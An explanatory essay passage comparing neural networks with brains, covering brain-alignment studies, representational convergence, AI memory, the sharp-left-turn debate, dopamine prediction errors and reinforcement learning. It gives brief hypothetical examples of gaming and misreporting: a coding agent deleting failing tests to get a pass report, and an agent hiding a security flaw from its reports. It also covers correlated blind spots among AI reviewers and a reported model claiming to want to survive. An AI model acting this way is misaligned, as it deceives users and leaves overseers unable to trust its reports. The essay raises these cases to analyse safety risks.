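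The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues have raised a similar objection about vision, where networks predict brain responses to photographs better than any rival theory. Suppose that most of the furry objects in a set of photographs are also round. A network that recognises objects by texture could then predict the activity of brain cells that respond to shape. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tested whether a good fit identifies the right model. It fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements, then generated artificial answers from each model in turn. The model that produced the answers was sometimes not the one that fitted them best.

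Bowers also co-wrote *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026). An earlier study had found that people take longer on problems for which AI models write more reasoning. Vankov and colleagues objected that this correlation does not show that people and models reason in the same way.

### Where the dispute stands

Defenders of the research accept much of the correction. In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase called the criticism of shuffled data "unequivocally correct", but warned against dismissing the whole field. Most of the studies he checked held out continuous stretches of recording for testing, and one with about 100 people per method found the link between next-word prediction and brain score. Hadidi and colleagues agree that their results apply to three datasets. Of 28 studies they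 reviewed that used other recordings, only one shuffled its data.

Researchers now mostly ask why the predictions succeed. Yang and colleagues found that language models predicted activity in many of the same brain regions in all three languages they tested, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset. However, the scores hardly changed from layer to layer, although the networks' representations did, and models that use context did not consistently outperform static word vectors. The researchers think the scores mainly reflect stable information about word meanings, so the scores are weak evidence that brains and networks compute in the same way. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports a match with brain activity only for models trained on human language, which supports the view that the match has something to do with language.

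Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, reached a more negative conclusion. He required a model to beat controls such as time-shifted copies of its own features, reproduce patterns that different brain recordings share, and pass two further tests. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. The shared-pattern test could detect a real match, because repeated recordings in one dataset passed it when Jia compared them with each other. But in another dataset, comparisons between people's brains also failed that test, so a language model's failure there is weak evidence that it differs from a brain.

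Larger models do not clearly match brains better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews studies in which brain scores rose with model size, but also one in which the advantage shrank or reversed after researchers controlled for larger models having more features. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found no systematic gain between about 7 billion and 14 billion weights. These results don't extend to today's leading models, which are much larger, but it isn't safe to assume that AI systems become more brain-like simply by becoming more capable.

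### Do different networks converge?

If networks resemble brains because both learn the structure of the same world, different networks should also come to resemble each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they do. As vision models and language models grow, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even though the vision models are trained only on images and the language models only on text. The paper proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

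One way to measure this is to give a vision model a set of photographs and a language model their captions. For each item, researchers list the k nearest neighbours in each model's representation and count how many appear on both lists:

agreement = average of (shared neighbours / k)

In an invented example with 1,000 photographs and k = 10, two models that share an average of three neighbours per photograph score 0.3. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/999) by chance.

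Other similarity measures produce much higher scores by chance, and these chance scores rise with the size of the network. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more ways to score well by luck. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both problems by shuffling the pairs of items many times and counting only similarity beyond what shuffling produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

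*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this result understates the convergence. The researchers joined all the items in each model's representation into a single tree with the smallest total length, then counted the links that two trees shared. This measures large-scale structure without requiring distances to match. Agreement remained after the correction and generally rose with model capacity, but it weakened as the measure required distances to match more closely. Different networks thus seem to learn much the same relations among things, but different distances between them.

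Some of this similarity comes from shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studied language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, found that randomly initialised models were more alike than trained ones. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the stages that process the input, and it was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that similar internal structures need not represent the same things. For example, a railway map and a wiring diagram could have the same pattern of connections.

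### Shared concepts and shared motives

Even if a network's representations matched a human brain's exactly, its motives would still be an open question. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a method that recovers a common space for different people's brain activity from the recordings alone, yet people with similar representations often want opposite things. A con artist, for example, needs an accurate idea of what the victim values and fears in order to cheat them.

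Decision theory separates what an agent expects from what it wants:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given action) × U(outcome)

P is the probability of each outcome, and U is how much the agent favours it. In an invented example, two coding agents are working on a program that fails its tests. Both predict that an honest repair has a 60% chance of passing the tests and pleasing the user, and that deleting the tests is certain to produce a pass report and displease the user. The first agent gives a pass report a value of 1 and cares about nothing else, so it values the repair at 0.6 and deletion at 1, and deletes the tests. The second gives a pleased user a value of 1, so it values the repair at 0.6 and deletion at 0, and makes the repair. Real networks probably don't store predictions and preferences so separately, but an accurate model of someone's wishes doesn't by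 itself lead a system to fulfil them.

Pretraining mainly improves a model's predictions. A model that has to predict both sermons and ransom notes must represent the aims of preachers and kidnappers, without adopting either. Post-training and instructions then strongly influence which of the many human patterns it follows. Human motives would not guarantee safety either, since human writing is full of ambition, revenge and deceit.

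Closer fits to the brain can likewise come from better knowledge about people. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT2-XL to predict recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, made while people read chapters of a Harry Potter book and while one person listened to stories. The predictions were worst for passages involving social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Further training on questions about people's feelings improved the match, especially for words with social content. This shows that the model represented feelings better, which would also help a manipulator. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* mentions hopes that brain-like models will be safer, but its experiments measured linguistic competence. Models deliberately trained to predict brain activity poorly did worse on a range of language tasks.

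Shared concepts can still make AI systems easier to direct. A model that already distinguishes honest statements from lies can follow an instruction to be honest, and developers can reward honesty without first teaching it the distinction. This is a good reply to the fear that AI will be too strange to understand what people want, but not to the fear that it will understand and do something else. Testing whether a system would do this requires situations in which it knows what people want but can score better by ignoring it.

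## Does it matter that language models do not remember as people do?

An AI system that understood people's wishes and meant to ignore them would usually need time to do serious damage. It might have to collect passwords or money over several weeks while hiding what it was doing. People often argue that language models cannot do this because they have no lasting memory. Their weights normally stay fixed in use and each new session starts with a fresh context window, so a plan made in one session would be lost by the next.

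### The comparison with amnesia

Boaz Barak's *Memento and Large Language Models* (2023) compared the model behind ChatGPT with the hero of the film *Memento*, who has anterograde amnesia, as did the real patient Henry Molaison. The hero remembers his life up to a violent attack but cannot form new memories, so he relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. The ChatGPT of that time knew nothing of events after 2021 and could handle only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at once. When Barak asked for a poem about the 2022 World Cup final, it named neither team, but after he pasted in a summary of the match, it named Argentina, France and the goalscorers.

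Some people conclude that models with such poor memories cannot scheme. Wendy Wee's *Not a Mastermind* argues that the design of language models leaves them nowhere to preserve a scheme, but accepts that they can still cause harm by imitating a schemer. The speaker in Learning Library's *Calming the AI Doom Narrative* (2025) doubts that adding a file of notes gives a model enough memory for long-term intent. Yann LeCun treats memory as one of several abilities that language models lack. In October 2024 he dismissed the idea of an existential threat and listed persistent memory among the things that a cat has and these models don't, according to Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*.

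Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, used the same comparison to explain why AI agents are less useful than they could be. In a 2025 post that Latent Space reproduces, he likened language models to a coworker with anterograde amnesia, who never builds expertise on the job.

Comparing language models to people with amnesia is an odd way to reassure anyone, though. The hero of *Memento* cannot form new memories, but he still has an aim and a way to pursue it. He spends the film hunting the man he blames for his wife's death.

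### Fast and slow learning in the brain

A system that learns quickly risks overwriting what it already knows, but protecting old knowledge slows new learning. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain solves this problem with two learning systems. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, learns quickly, while the neocortex, the main part of the cortex, learns slowly. The hippocampus stores each episode as a separate pattern of activity. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (2026) explains that the neocortex uses overlapping patterns and gradually picks up what many experiences have in common.

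The hippocampus also seems to help train the neocortex. When an animal moves around, certain hippocampal cells become active in particular places. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes recordings in which the same patterns recur, faster, while the animal rests or sleeps. On the standard account, this replay lets the neocortex learn from an episode many times. Consistent with this, damage to the hippocampus harms recent memories more than old ones in several species. A patient like Molaison can therefore keep much of what he knew before the damage but can hardly add to it.

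The neocortex cannot simply learn faster by itself, because its dense connections make memories share neurons. *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function* explains that new knowledge acquired quickly in such a network would replace existing knowledge. Researchers first demonstrated this effect, called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting, in artificial networks. *A complementary systems account of word learning* describes how a sudden change in the training examples can erase what a network learned earlier. To avoid this, the network has to learn slowly, with old examples mixed with the new ones.

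An invented network with two weights shows how it happens. The network predicts how friendly a dog will be to you:

friendliness = w₁ × (is a dog) + w₂ × (belongs to you)

Each feature counts as 1 if true and 0 if not. Both weights start at 1, so your own dog scores 2 and a strange dog scores 1. Then the strange dog bites you, and its correct score becomes 0. Training on the strange dog alone lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1, because the second feature is 0 for that dog. Your own dog's score falls from 2 to 1, although its correct score is still 2. If training alternates between the two dogs, it reaches w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, which gives both dogs the correct score.

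Giving each dog a separate input would also prevent the damage, since changing the weight for one dog would not affect the other's score. But then nothing the network learned about either dog would help it with a third. The hippocampus is similar in that its patterns barely overlap, whereas the neocortex uses overlapping patterns, which allow it to generalise.

Neuroscientists now doubt that the division of labour is so clear. People can learn the structure behind a set of events within minutes, and the hippocampus may be involved. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* argues that there is not enough evidence for two memory systems that differ in speed and stability. The comparison with AI depends only partly on this dispute, because catastrophic forgetting occurs in artificial networks however the brain works.

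### Where weights, context and notes fit

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Seth Herd matched three kinds of memory in AI agents with kinds of human memory. The table follows his scheme and adds the main way each match fails.

| Human memory | Closest match in an AI agent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, or what a person has in mind | Context window | People can hold only a few items in mind, but some context windows hold a million tokens |
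| Episodic memory, which depends on the hippocampus | Saved notes and transcripts that software searches | Nothing like sleep moves the notes into the weights |
| General knowledge and skills | Weights, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | A person's knowledge changes every day, but weights normally change only when developers train the model again |

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy similarly compares knowledge in a model's weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. A model that answers questions about a book from its weights alone is often roughly right, but it does much better with the relevant chapter in its context window.

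Patel offered a calculation that helps explain the difference. Meta trained Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the space in the weights for each training token is

70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits

The model stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for every token in its context window, roughly 35 million times the storage its weights provide per token of training data. Little of that is new information, since the token itself would fit in a few bytes. But these results let the model use the exact text in its context window, while its weights keep only a heavily compressed trace of most of its training data.

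The amnesiac Molaison could still improve at some physical skills through practice, even though he did not remember practising. A model with fixed weights cannot gain lasting skills this way, but it has one advantage over him, because its context window can hold several long books word for word.

Developers can read an agent's notes, delete them, or give the agent a clean start before a sensitive task, but nobody can read the contents of a person's hippocampus. This difference limits the analogy between the two and matters for safety, because a memory made of text is easier to supervise than a human one, provided that developers know where all the notes are and that the notes mean what they appear to mean.

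### Keeping to a plan without remembering it

Barak concluded that notes and a limited context are enough for reasoning of any length. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works this way. At each step, it uses only its current state, one of a finite number, and the contents of one memory cell, yet it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

Errors are a more serious obstacle. In an invented example, an agent works on a project for 1,000 sessions, and each session has a 1% chance of leaving a mistake in the notes that ruins the project. The chance that the project survives is

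0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or 0.004%

If a check at the end of each session catches 99% of these mistakes, the risk per session falls to 0.01%, and the chance of success rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Barak pointed out that computer scientists have many ways to get reliable results from unreliable parts, such as error-correcting codes, so he saw no fundamental barrier.

Agents have since become much better at long tasks. According to *You Exist In The Long Context*, context windows grew about a thousandfold in two years, and many early criticisms of language models were really about how small those windows were. The speaker in the 2025 video said agents worked for minutes, or at most a few hours, on tightly defined tasks. By late 2026, they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

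Memory may still matter despite these successes. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has tracked a rapid rise in the length of tasks that agents can complete. Herd suggested that METR's test tasks may happen to need little memory. He noted that people with severe amnesia can follow written instructions in an office but never learn the quirks of the job. Someone with a normal memory who enters data every day soon notices which two fields customers tend to mix up. An agent without memory has to discover this again each time, or depend on someone to write it down.

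Notes also help only if the agent finds the right one at the right moment. *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component* points out that people often recall facts without looking for them. For example, someone booking a repair may suddenly remember that the last technician had trouble parking. An agent that has to search its notes would need a reason to search for parking. The essay also mentions the countless details of "how we do things here" that distinguish experienced staff from new ones.

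Researchers are working on ways for models to keep learning after release. They can fine-tune a model on new material, though Herd reported that this has sometimes caused catastrophic forgetting, a problem he thought newer methods had almost eliminated. Another approach, test-time training, adds small networks whose weights change while the model is in use. Products have mostly relied on simpler methods. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, one reader of Herd's post noticed that the model recalled facts from earlier conversations either fully or not at all. This suggested that software was looking up old text, since learning in the weights would probably have produced vaguer recall. In October 2025, Karpathy said that agents still lacked continual learning and that fixing this and other shortcomings would take about a decade.

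A model may need much less memory to carry out a harmful plan than to be a good employee. It may not even need notes. If its weights lead it to pursue a certain aim whenever it is in a certain situation, it can work out the same plan again in each session. For example, an agent that checks a company's software every week might find the same security flaw each time and leave it out of the report, because training rewarded reports with few problems. The flaw could stay hidden all year even though the agent remembers nothing from one week to the next.

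Under the three-step test, forgetting removes one cause of long-term scheming, the memory of having decided on a scheme. But saved notes and stable tendencies in the weights can take the place of that memory. Forgetting is most reassuring when a model improvises a plan during an ordinary chat and cannot write it down. It is much less reassuring for agents with their own files. Companies have good reason to build such agents, because agents that forget are not very useful.

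Better memory would also bring a risk that models without lasting memory largely avoid. Herd argues that an agent's behaviour can drift as it stores new beliefs, even if its basic values stay the same. An agent committed to helping people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, save that conclusion, and apply its values differently from then on. Tests before release would not reveal this. Herd had little evidence at the time that such drift happens. He mentioned reports that ChatGPT, using the name "Nova", had claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, perhaps partly because of its memory feature, but he had not looked into them closely. He proposed testing the idea by giving agents memory in simulated worlds.

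### Copies and restored states

Some differences between AI and human memory favour the AI. A surgeon needs years to pass on her skills, and some of them die with her. Developers can copy a model's weights exactly, so every copy has all the original's abilities. If they train one copy in a new skill, they can install the changed weights wherever the model runs. Geoffrey Hinton is referring to this sharing when he calls digital computation superior to biological computation.

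Thousands of copies of the same model can therefore respond to a situation in the same way without communicating, just as one copy does from week to week. This matters when developers use AI systems to check each other. For example, if each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a program, three reviewers whose mistakes are independent would all miss it only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Three copies of one model with the same blind spot could all miss it 10% of the time, as often as a single reviewer.

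Software can also return an agent to an earlier state. Barak called a simple version of this "time travel" and considered it a huge advantage that models have over the hero of *Memento*. He asked ChatGPT to prove that there are finitely many prime numbers, which is false, and it produced a confident but wrong argument. To find out which facts it needed before answering, he had it list the questions that its answer had tried to settle, looked them up on Google, and gave it summaries of what he found. When he repeated the request, ChatGPT replied that no such proof was possible because there are infinitely many primes.

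Restoring a state helps both safety testers and attackers. Testers can put an agent in exactly the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which no psychologist can do with a person. An attacker can also try one trick after another on the same saved state until something works, and the agent will not remember the failed attempts. (Whether having copies would make an AI less inclined to protect itself is a separate question.)

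Judging AI systems by their forgetfulness gives a poor picture of what they can do as a group. A single session may not change a model's weights, but developers can train the next version on records of millions of sessions.

### What one generation passes to the next

A related dispute concerns memory on a much longer timescale. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicted that AI abilities will at some point take a "sharp left turn", in which a system suddenly becomes very capable in areas far beyond its training and the methods that kept it under control stop working. His main example is human evolution. Humans use machines to travel faster and higher and carry heavier loads than any other animal, although natural selection never trained them to build aircraft. Soares says that an AI could make such a jump without improving its own design, since humans overtook other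 animals without redesigning their brains.

Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that human abilities rose suddenly for a reason that does not apply to AI. Almost everything that animals learn dies with them, and only changes in the genome carry over. Humans found a way round this bottleneck by passing on knowledge through culture. Pope estimated the effect by assuming that a brain makes two learning updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

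2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

In the same 20 years, natural selection adjusts the population's genes once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change (1.2 billion / 10,000 = 120,000).

These inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the fraction that survives. If it were one part in 100 million, culture would be only 12 times as fast. The calculation also treats one brain update as equal to one round of natural selection, although nobody has a common unit for the two. Pope thought a brain update probably achieves more, which would make the gap larger. The estimate makes it plausible that culture sped up progress enormously, but it is too uncertain to show by how much.

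AI developers, Pope argued, have no comparable store of lost learning to unlock. They do not train billions of short-lived networks, discard what each one learned, and then make one small change to the design. They put most of their computing power into a single large model, in which every training step builds on the one before. They do usually start each new generation of models from random weights. But a new leading model uses so much more computation than the last that, in Pope's view, reusing the old model's training would not produce a similar jump. He concluded that evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI abilities. (He has a separate argument about whether human goals are evidence about the goals of AI.)

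Pope's argument depends on the claim that human abilities rose because people became better at passing on what they learned to the next generation, which is uncertain. Many animals also pass on some of what they learn, for example through imitation, though far less than humans do through speech. Better transmission between generations may instead have resulted from something else, such as the use of fire or cooperation in larger groups.

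Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to be a close guide. But he thinks Pope explains only part of how culture works. Besides passing on ideas, people have to pick out the good ones and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models could not do this to any significant degree, since they could build on their own discoveries only within a context window or during training. If a later system gains the full ability, a jump in capabilities could still be ahead. Byrnes expected the change to happen more gradually than in a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years.

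Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected that the human case must count as some evidence, since people would surely expect AI to advance more gradually if civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years. He is right about the probability, but this does not settle how much weight the evidence deserves. The human case has almost no weight if Pope has correctly identified the only cause of the human jump and AI development lacks it, and a little weight if he is only probably right.

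Pope accepted that AI progress could speed up in two other ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply once they contribute more than humans do, or they could seek out new training data for themselves. He expected both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and easier to manage because researchers could run experiments along the way. Mowshowitz replied that both processes closely resemble culture, since each generation of AI would help to train the next. He thought many fast copies of an AI researcher could compress progress into a few years or even months, which would be sharp enough.

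The first of Pope's loops has begun. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. It is harder to say whether AI already contributes more than humans do, which is the point at which Pope expected the sharp rise, because writing code is only part of research. Even a speed-up far smaller than the factor of 100,000 that Pope estimated for culture could be dangerous if each new model needs safety testing that does not speed up at the same rate.

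## Does it matter that networks do not learn as animals do?

Pope's estimate treated updates in a brain and steps of evolution as comparable units. Comparisons between different kinds of learning are often this loose, but one has been very successful. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that certain cells in monkeys' brains behave much like a quantity in an equation that computer scientists had devised for training machines.

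### Dopamine and prediction errors

The equation comes from temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s. They drew on experiments suggesting that animals learn only when something surprises them. For example, a rat that always gets food after a light learns that the light predicts food. If researchers then add a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food.

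Temporal-difference learning gives each moment a value V, which is the total reward that the learner expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. At each step, it calculates a prediction error δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(present)

Here r is the present reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(present). It doesn't have to wait for the final outcome, because a change in its expectations already shows that an earlier prediction was too high or too low.

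In an invented example, a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update adds half of the error. On the first trial, the juice produces an error of 1, so the value of the moment when juice is due rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the light leads to a moment that already has a value of 0.5, so the error at the light is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the light's value rises to 0.225. After many trials, the values settle at 1 for the moment when juice is due and 0.9 for the light. The value just before the light stays at about 0, because the monkey cannot predict when the light will come.

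| Event after training | Calculation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| The light appears | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 | +0.81 |
| The juice arrives on time | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) described the same pattern in dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that send the chemical dopamine to areas involved in motivation and action. Before training, most of these cells fired a short burst when a monkey received juice. After several days of training, they fired when a light came on before the juice and no longer responded to the juice itself. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped well below its resting rate exactly when the juice was due, over a second after the light. A cell that responded only to rewards would have stayed at its resting rate. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine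 neurons responded in these ways.

The two fields have continued to exchange ideas. AI researchers later improved their systems by having them learn many predictions, some optimistic and some pessimistic, instead of a single average. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) asked whether brains do this too.

The method needs only a small change to the learning rule. Suppose a cue leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability. If positive and negative errors count equally, the prediction settles at the average, 5. If positive errors count three times as much, it settles at 7.5, because the upward pull, 3 × (10 − 7.5), then equals the downward pull, 7.5. If negative errors count three times as much, it settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 drops would therefore produce a negative error when the prediction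 is 7.5 and a positive error when it is 2.5.

Dabney and colleagues found such a split in recordings from mice that received one of seven randomly chosen amounts of liquid. When the mice got 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine cells fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Under the original theory, the cells' firing rates should all have changed in the same direction.

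Neuroscientists still argue about how much the theory explains. Gershman, Assad and colleagues call its original form "probably too simple" in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (2024). In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026), Dudhabhate and Costa count the basic finding among the most replicated in neuroscience but expect researchers either to improve the theory substantially or to abandon it. Dopamine also responds when an animal gets a different reward of similar value to the one it expected, and it contributes to learning when there is no reward at all. In the rat experiments reported in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, artificial bursts of dopamine helped the animals learn which events go together but did not make the cues themselves valuable.

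For *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone meant sugar water. Mice that had a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn this, while mice that had ten minutes needed only 8.8. The total training time was about the same, so fitting in about ten times as many trials did not speed up learning. Standard temporal-difference models do not predict this. Burke and colleagues prefer a theory in which each reward triggers learning about the cues that came before it.

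*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) argues that experiments by Qian, Burrell and colleagues support temporal-difference learning against such challenges. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls that interpretation premature, because the animals may have treated different cues as equivalent.

Even if the original theory is exactly right, it explains how a learner comes to predict reward, not what the reward is. Evolution made juice rewarding to thirsty monkeys, whereas developers choose what counts as reward for a machine.

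### Backpropagation and the brain

A dopamine neuron sends much the same signal to many cells at once. Large networks learn from more specific information, since gradient descent uses a separate slope for every weight. Backpropagation calculates these slopes by working backwards from the error at the output.

A chain of two weights is enough to show how it works. The output is w₂ × w₁ × x, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and the target. In an invented example, x is 1, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 2 and the target is 3. The output is 1, so the error is 1 − 3 = −2. The slopes are:

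- for w₂: error × w₁ × x = −2 × 0.5 × 1 = −1
- for w₁: error × w₂ × x = −2 × 2 × 1 = −4

The slope for the first weight, w₁, depends on the second weight, w₂, because w₂ determines how strongly a change in w₁ affects the output. A computer can look up w₂, but the brain has no known mechanism for transmitting the strength of later synapses back to earlier ones. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, raised this kind of objection in 1989, and many neuroscientists concluded that brains cannot use backpropagation.

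Brains might still do something similar. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that an artificial network can learn when fixed random connections carry the error backwards, because the forward weights gradually adjust to fit them. This worked much less well in later tests on difficult image recognition. In 2020, Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed that feedback connections slightly change the activity of neurons, and that these changes guide how the synapses adjust. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* models dopamine in one part of the striatum, an area that helps select actions, as an error signal that trains one pathway of a layered network. Nobody has yet shown that any such scheme explains learning across the cortex.

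Hinton has suggested that backpropagation may be better than whatever the brain does. In a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he said that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. This is a fair point about how much knowledge fits into each connection, but GPT-4 was also trained on vastly more text than any person could read. A learning method can store knowledge efficiently and still need a great many examples to learn it.

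Whether networks learn as animals do hardly matters to how dangerous they are, because developers can use backpropagation to train a network towards any objective they choose, good or bad. The answer could matter for forecasts of how capable AI will become, but researchers can measure the abilities of existing systems without knowing how brains learn.

### How much data a child and a model need

Language models train on far more words than children encounter. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, that is about 25 trillion words, or about 250,000 times as many.

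Children also learn from what they see and do. In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

He estimated the text used to train a large language model at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, or 50 times less. But most of what the eye receives is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to speak fluently. Vision therefore can't be the main reason children need so few words.

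In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, entrants could train their models on either 10 million or 100 million words. On the competition's tests, which mainly covered grammar and understanding short texts, the winning design outscored models trained on trillions of words. This shows that a network can learn a great deal about language from as many words as a child hears. The best entries still didn't learn as a child does, since they went over the same text many times. In the second competition, in 2024, entries that used more computation generally scored higher, which suggests that computation can partly make up for a lack of data. None of these small models could do the work of a current AI agent.

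A trained model can also learn much faster than its training would suggest. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that pretraining should be compared to evolution, which is slow and needs vast experience, rather than to human learning. He compares human learning to what a model does with its context window, where it can pick up a new task from an explanation or a few examples. Buckman acknowledges one weakness in his analogy: models have more weights than human DNA has letters. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold two bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes in total. The 70 billion weights of Llama 3 take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, nearly 200 times as much.

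Whether the need for so much data makes AI less dangerous depends on how easily a system can practise. Suppose, for illustration, that a model needs 100,000 attempts to learn a skill. If the skill is breaking into computers, the model can practise on thousands of simulated networks at once, so poor data efficiency mostly raises the cost of training. The developer pays that cost once and can then copy the weights. If the skill is growing a dangerous virus, and each attempt takes a laboratory several weeks, 100,000 attempts are not feasible. The model would have to rely on what people have written, on simulations, or on skills that carry over from other tasks. In such areas, the need for many examples limits risk, but that limit could disappear if developers find a method that learns from fewer.

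### Imitators, squirrels and ghosts

Sutton, who helped invent temporal-difference learning, argued in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that language models learn in fundamentally the wrong way, because they mimic people instead of finding out for themselves what works. He considers a goal essential to intelligence, and says predicting the next token doesn't count as one because the prediction doesn't influence what comes next. He also said that a model that imitates text has no standard for judging its actions, as a reinforcement learner does with reward, so there is no right thing for it to say.

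Sutton also denies that animals learn from examples of correct behaviour. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said, and he thinks infants mostly wave their hands about and see what happens. Patel replied that nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so young people have to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the trial and error that humans share with other animals.

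Andrej Karpathy responded a few days later in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He agreed that language models are nothing like animals, but disagreed about where animals' abilities come from. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, which is too soon for it to have learned by moving its muscles at random. In his view, evolution has already provided most of what the animal needs, and much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing. Developers cannot repeat evolution, so they use pretraining as a crude replacement. He calls the result a ghost, an imperfect copy of humanity made from its documents.

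Patel objected, in his interview with Karpathy, that the genome is too small to encode the strength of every synapse. He suggested that evolution mainly provides an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining provides both, because a network that learns to continue all kinds of text also acquires general ways of solving problems.

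Sutton was mainly predicting that language models are a dead end. But if he is right that they have no goals, that would also be reassuring, because a system without goals has no reason to interfere with people.

His description fits pretraining well. The text is fixed in advance, so the network's predictions cannot change what comes next. But imitation can still produce goal-directed behaviour. A program trained only to copy the moves of strong chess players will tend to win games, although nobody rewarded it for winning, because those players were trying to win.

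His description doesn't fit the reinforcement learning that developers now use in post-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, is an unusually clear example, because the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model without first training it on worked solutions. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and simple rules checked the results. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began to write longer answers and go back over its own steps.

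In simplified form, the training rule was:

change in weight = η × (reward − average reward) × ∂(ln p)/∂w

Here η is the step size and p is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. In an invented case, a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Training therefore makes the correct answers more likely, with a factor of 0.75, and the wrong ones less likely, with a factor of −0.25. If all eight are correct, the factor is zero and the model learns nothing, much as a monkey's dopamine neurons do not respond to juice that arrives on time. (The analogy is partial, since temporal-difference learning calculates an error at every moment, while this rule gives the same factor to every word of an answer.)

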